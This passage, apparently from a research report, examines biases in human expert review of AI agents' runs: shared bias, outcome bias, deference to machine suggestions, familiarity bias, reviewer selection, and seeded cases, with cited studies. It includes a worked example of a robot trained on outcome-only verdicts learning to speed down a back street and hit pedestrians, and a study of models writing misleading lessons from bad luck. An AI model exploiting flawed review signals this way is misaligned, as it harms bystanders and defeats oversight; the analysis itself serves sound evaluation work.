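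Suppose a fifth of all trips are unsafe. One inspector catches 90 per cent of unsafe trips and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones, while two others each catch 50 per cent and wrongly flag 20 per cent. If the first inspector calls a trip unsafe and the other two call it safe, a majority vote would pass it. Under the model, the probability that a trip is unsafe and gets these verdicts is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.045, and the probability that it is safe and gets them is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0256. The probability that this trip was unsafe is therefore 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0256), or 64 per cent.

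The method assumes that every case has one true verdict and that reviewers err independently. It will rate a reviewer who follows a stricter rule for good reasons as unreliable and give her verdicts less weight.

Other methods keep each reviewer's labels separate. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes training a separate model on each reviewer's labels, which can take prohibitively long with many reviewers. Evidence that these methods help is mixed. *Crowd disagreement about medical images is informative* (2018) cites earlier work in which learning a weight for each expert beat averaging their grades of diabetic eye disease, but in its own experiment with skin lesion images, removing the disagreement gave the best results. According to *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification* (2024), most such methods still end by combining the reviewers' labels into one.

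An agent has to do the same, because it can carry out only one action. With separate models, developers can at least see whose rule they are following and could, for example, penalise any action that one of the modelled experts would call dangerous. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start grading, and referring cases that divide them to a human when the system is in use. Referring cases to a human would suit a sepsis agent better than a delivery robot, which often can't wait for an answer.

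## Systematic bias in expert verdicts

Reviewers can agree with one another and still all be wrong in the same direction. If every pavement inspector grades a robot's trips half a point too harshly, the differences between their grades and the intraclass correlation don't change, so nobody would suspect a problem from the agreement figures.

### Three sources of error

The grade that reviewer j gives to case i has four parts:

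$$x_{ij} = T_i + b + a_j + e_{ij}$$

T is the grade the case deserves under the standard, and b is a leaning that all reviewers share. The term a is the reviewer's own leaning, such as psychiatrist C's low grades for boundaries, and e is noise. If k reviewers grade a case independently and the developer averages their grades, the mean squared error is

$$\text{MSE} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2}{k}$$

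Suppose the noise has a variance of 0.6, the individual leanings have a variance of 0.3, and the shared bias is 0.5 grades.

| Reviewers per case | From shared bias | From individual leanings | From noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.26 |

Adding reviewers cannot bring the error below 0.25. Reducing the bias may be cheaper than adding reviewers. If the developer halves the bias, three reviewers have an error of 0.36, about the same as nine reviewers with the full bias.

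Adding reviewers who share a bias can make a wrong verdict more likely. Suppose an attempt deserves a 3.2, any average below 3 triggers a penalty, and the bias lowers every grade by half a point. If the other errors follow a normal distribution, a single reviewer wrongly penalises the attempt 62 per cent of the time. A panel of nine does so 83 per cent of the time, because its average tends to be closer to the biased value of 2.7.

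### Judging a decision by how it turned out

An auditor who reads a patient's record usually learns whether the patient recovered. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested how this knowledge affects verdicts. They took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient and wrote a second version of each, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one temporary. They divided the cases at random into two sets and gave them to 112 practising anaesthesiologists, who didn't know the purpose of the study.

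The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it changed from permanent to temporary. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

In experiments on medical decisions and gambles, Baron and Hershey (1988) found that participants rated the decision maker's thinking as better when the outcome was good. A bad outcome can be fair evidence of a bad decision if the reviewer knows less than the decision maker did, but these participants understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. Those who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't count, so telling reviewers to ignore the outcome may achieve little.

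One remedy is to hide the outcome from reviewers. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety website, recommends this for anyone classifying diagnostic mistakes, but gives no measurement of its effect. Caplan and colleagues compared judgments made by reviewers who knew one of two outcomes, so their figures don't show how reviewers would judge without knowing the outcome.

With an agent, the developer can stop the recording at the moment of decision. An instructor would then see the clearance for BAW123's direct climb but not the safe crossing that followed. But later events sometimes reveal a danger the reviewer had overlooked, so she can record a verdict, watch the rest and then record a second verdict next to the first.

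*How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 audit that concealed a great deal from its reviewers. The agents operated phone apps by tapping and swiping. Human experts checked 3,487 steps from 313 runs and marked, for example, whether the agent had left a workable path or got into a loop. For each step, they saw the task, an expert's route, the action and five frames from the screen recording. They did not see which model was acting, which version of the instructions it had, what labels a program had given the step, or whether the run succeeded.

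It was sensible to hide from the experts whether a run had succeeded, because 51 per cent of the successful runs in the full study contained a detour or loop that a reviewer pleased with the result might excuse. The program's labels agreed well with the experts' final ones, with kappas from 0.77 to 0.87. But no second group of experts saw the hidden information, so the audit can't show how much difference hiding it made.

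### When bad luck becomes a penalty

Outcome bias does more damage when the agent is trained on the verdicts. Suppose the delivery robot can take a busy market street or a longer back street, and can drive carefully or fast. On the market street, people looking at their phones sometimes walk into the robot after it has stopped. On the back street it meets few people, but when it drives fast it occasionally hits one. The agent loses between 0.1 and 0.4 points per trip for the time it takes, and 20 points for each "unsafe" verdict.

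| Route and driving | Time cost | Trips with contact | Average cost if reviewers mark every contact unsafe | Average cost if they mark all fast driving unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market street, careful | 0.2 | 3% | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| Market street, fast | 0.1 | 6% | 1.30 | 20.1 |
| Back street, careful | 0.4 | 0.1% | 0.42 | 0.4 |
| Back street, fast | 0.3 | 0.5% | 0.40 | 20.3 |

If reviewers judge how the robot drives, it learns to go carefully through the market. If they judge only whether it hits someone, it learns to avoid the market, where it was unlucky, and to speed down the back street, where it hits about five people in every 1,000 trips. A sepsis agent can't choose its patients, but it could learn to avoid the treatments that the sickest patients usually receive, because many of those patients die even with good care.

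Language models make a related mistake when they write lessons for their own later use. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) created 256 artificial office tasks, each with a reliable tool and a less reliable one. In the key test, a scripted agent chose the reliable tool, which failed by chance. A model then wrote a lesson from this run. A fresh session of the same model read the lesson and chose a tool for the next run. This session also had the full record of both tools, so it could have checked the lesson.

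The 11 models chose the worse tool in an average of 11.6 per cent of runs with the lesson and 0.4 per cent with an irrelevant note. Most of the effect came from tasks where the record included no statement that failures were independent, so one could read a failure as a sign of a current fault. The opposite mistake, staying with the worse tool after a lucky success, hardly increased.

Two changes to the writing instructions reduced the rate. Asking the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand lowered it to 7.5 per cent. Using the same instruction for successes and failures, with the option of saying that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1 per cent. Neither change worked well enough on every model to meet the criterion Nakayashiki had set in advance. Both would be easy to add to a human reviewer's form, but their effect on models does not prove that they would affect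 physicians.

### Deferring to a machine's suggestion

Developers may have a model review an agent's runs first and show its verdicts to the human reviewers, who then tend to move towards them. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates on the screen. Their results improved overall, but wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement at a rate of about 7 per cent. The AI system's estimate had almost as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own earlier one. Its influence grew under time pressure, which is a concern if reviewers are paid by the case.

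Training in the use of AI doesn't prevent automation bias. The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the three correct recommendations had the same effect in both groups, scores on the three cases with faulty recommendations were about 28 points lower.

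Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest, and experts would have the same reason to trust a good learned reviewer.

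Deference also biases any test that scores a model against labels from people who saw its suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had crowdworkers label the themes in 200 excerpts from community conversations, with five people per excerpt. The majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40 per cent when workers had no help, and by 81 to 87 per cent when other workers saw GPT-4's labels first, depending on how the screen presented them. GPT-4's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels hadn't changed.

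The suggestions also made the workers agree more with one another, which would look like an improvement in an agreement statistic. The effect on experts may be smaller, because they have more knowledge than crowdworkers with which to judge a suggestion.

The usual remedy is to have reviewers record their own verdicts before seeing the machine's, which has a measured effect. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and a list of 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI system's output from the start, and eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis.

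| | AI output shown from the start | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI system had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI system was wrong (clearer findings) | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy when the AI system was right (clearer findings) | 96% | 94% |
| Average time per X-ray | 189 seconds | 191 seconds |

The differences are small, and with 19 participants some could be due to chance. If they are real, diagnosing first raises accuracy by 4 points when the machine is wrong and lowers it by 2 when the machine is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the machine is wrong more than a third of the time. The radiologists who diagnosed first hardly used the advice, revising only 5 per cent of the diagnoses on which they and the machine differed.

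That stubbornness is a drawback in a clinic but useful in an audit, because a developer who wants to know how often the learned reviewer errs needs human verdicts that it hasn't influenced. The extra time was negligible, so there is little reason to show the machine's verdict first.

When reviewers need to see the machine's suggestion, a warning can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked with ChatGPT recommendations, half of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The signal can't reveal errors that all three models share.

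### Preferring the familiar technique

Reinforcement learning can find solutions that no expert would have tried, and an expert may mark them down because they look wrong. The instructors who gave Hawk better marks than Falcon for technique may have had this bias.

*Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) tested whether air traffic controllers favor advice that matches their own style. The researchers recorded how 16 professional controllers solved a conflict between two aircraft, disguised the scene, and later presented each controller with advice that supposedly came from a machine. Some of the advice was the controller's own earlier solution. Controllers accepted advice in their own style more often, agreed with it more and responded to it faster.

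In TU Delft's *Studying factors underlying automation acceptance*, controllers also rejected 61 of the 256 replays of their own solutions, or 23.8 per cent. They may have distrusted the machine or changed their minds. In a follow-up study, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn had 14 controllers solve the same conflict four times, and only ten solved it consistently. Inconsistency could therefore explain some of the rejections.

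The follow-up also compared each controller's own solution with a colleague's different but acceptable one. This is the better test of familiarity, because both solutions are safe. The effect was small in this comparison, which involved a group of nine trainees and a handful of experienced controllers.

In a larger study, *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues gave 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden three kinds of advice: in their own style, in the group's style, or from a reinforcement learning agent trained to keep aircraft apart with the shortest detours. The kind of advice affected how readily controllers accepted it and how far they agreed with it. They were more positive about the agent's solutions when the distance it aimed to keep between aircraft was close to the one they preferred.

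That last result may not be a bias. A controller who likes to keep aircraft eight miles apart may reject a plan for six because she thinks it leaves too little room for error. The review form should therefore ask "Is this safe?" and "Would you have done it this way?" as separate questions, a distinction that Festor and colleagues also drew. Asking both is a sensible precaution, but no one has yet measured its effect on familiarity bias.

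Developers can also hide whether a human or a machine made the decision, which the evidence suggests has a modest benefit. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from an AI, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor how much they relied on the advice. The controllers in the follow-up likewise viewed a human source more favourably in a questionnaire. Reviewers may still guess the source. One of Project Bluebird's agents issued an instruction every 22 seconds, which would identify it as a machine. Hiding the source also leaves the technique visible.

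Mixing human and machine cases has a further advantage. If reviewers grade everyone half a point too harshly, the bias cancels when the developer subtracts the average human grade from the agent's:

$$(T_{\text{agent}} + b) - (T_{\text{human}} + b) = T_{\text{agent}} - T_{\text{human}}$$

When expert verdicts on agents and humans are compared, a bias against machines or unfamiliar technique doesn't cancel out, because it affects only the verdicts on agents. The comparison also needs human cases of similar difficulty. Carvell and colleagues mixed trainees' and agents' runs when they measured agreement among instructors, which shows that mixing is practical, but they compared how consistent the grades were, not how lenient.

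Zhang and colleagues' audit hid the model's identity from reviewers but showed them an expert's route, which could have led them to treat other workable routes as mistakes.

### Who selects and pays the reviewers

Selecting reviewers can turn individual leanings that would have averaged out into a shared bias. Suppose a developer gives nine candidates a trial round and keeps the three who graded the agent highest. If the candidates' leanings have a variance of 0.3, as in the first example, and the trial was long enough to average out the noise, these three will be about 0.55 grades too lenient on average. This can happen without the developer intending it. She may find that the lenient reviewers "understand the system" better, or the strict ones may stop accepting work because nobody acts on their findings.

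Payment can have a similar effect if reviewers expect more work after a favourable report. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians all worked for the company behind the test, but no outside clinicians graded the same conversations, so it is unclear whether they were lenient. An employer's interest evidently doesn't always decide the result, since NATS supplied the instructors who assessed two agents from a project it belongs to, and they failed both agents on Safety.

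A proper test of whether experts' verdicts depend on who hires them would be to give the same trajectories to two panels drawn at random from one pool, and tell one panel that the developer had hired it and the other that a regulator had. Nobody appears to have done this for AI agents, so the case for outside reviewers is based on incentives, not a measured effect. AHRQ PSNet recommends an independent panel for reviewing harm to patients. To review an agent, a third party could draw reviewers by lot from a list of qualified people and fix their fee before they see any cases.

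Outside reviewers still belong to the same profession. If everyone in it learned the same technique at the same college, a panel from another employer will prefer that technique too.

### Planting cases with known answers

Seeded cases are cases whose correct verdict the organisers already know, hidden among the ordinary ones. They measure bias and don't remove it, but a developer who knows its size can correct for it. If reviewers reject a share s of the planted unsafe cases and a share f of the planted safe ones, and they reject a share r of the agent's real decisions, the estimated rate of unsafe decisions is

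$$\frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

The doses in the simulated intensive care ward were seeds of this kind. The physicians there rejected 83 per cent of the unsafe doses and 29 per cent of the safe ones. If they rejected 32 per cent of a real agent's recommendations, the estimated share of unsafe recommendations would be (0.32 − 0.29)/(0.83 − 0.29), or 5.6 per cent.

The correction requires a large number of seeds. The 29 per cent figure comes from 152 safe doses and has a standard error of almost 4 points. That error alone makes the corrected estimate uncertain by more than 6 points either way, so the true rate could easily be zero or 12 per cent.

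Seeds are better at revealing a large bias. The organisers can copy the design of Caplan and colleagues by giving one trajectory two endings and sending each version to different reviewers. They need about 40 reviews of each version to detect a difference as large as 65 against 35 per cent with the usual 80 per cent power, which takes about 13 hours in total at ten minutes a review. They can test for deference by attaching a wrong machine verdict to some cases. To test for the effect of familiarity, they can include an unusual manoeuvre that a simulator has shown to be safe even with slow climbs and late replies.

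Someone has to decide the right answer for every seeded case, which is easy when the case is a tenfold overdose and hard when the question is whether a robot showed consideration. If the organisers plant only clear cases, they learn nothing about how reviewers handle disputed ones, but including disputed cases puts the organisers' own bias into the answer key.
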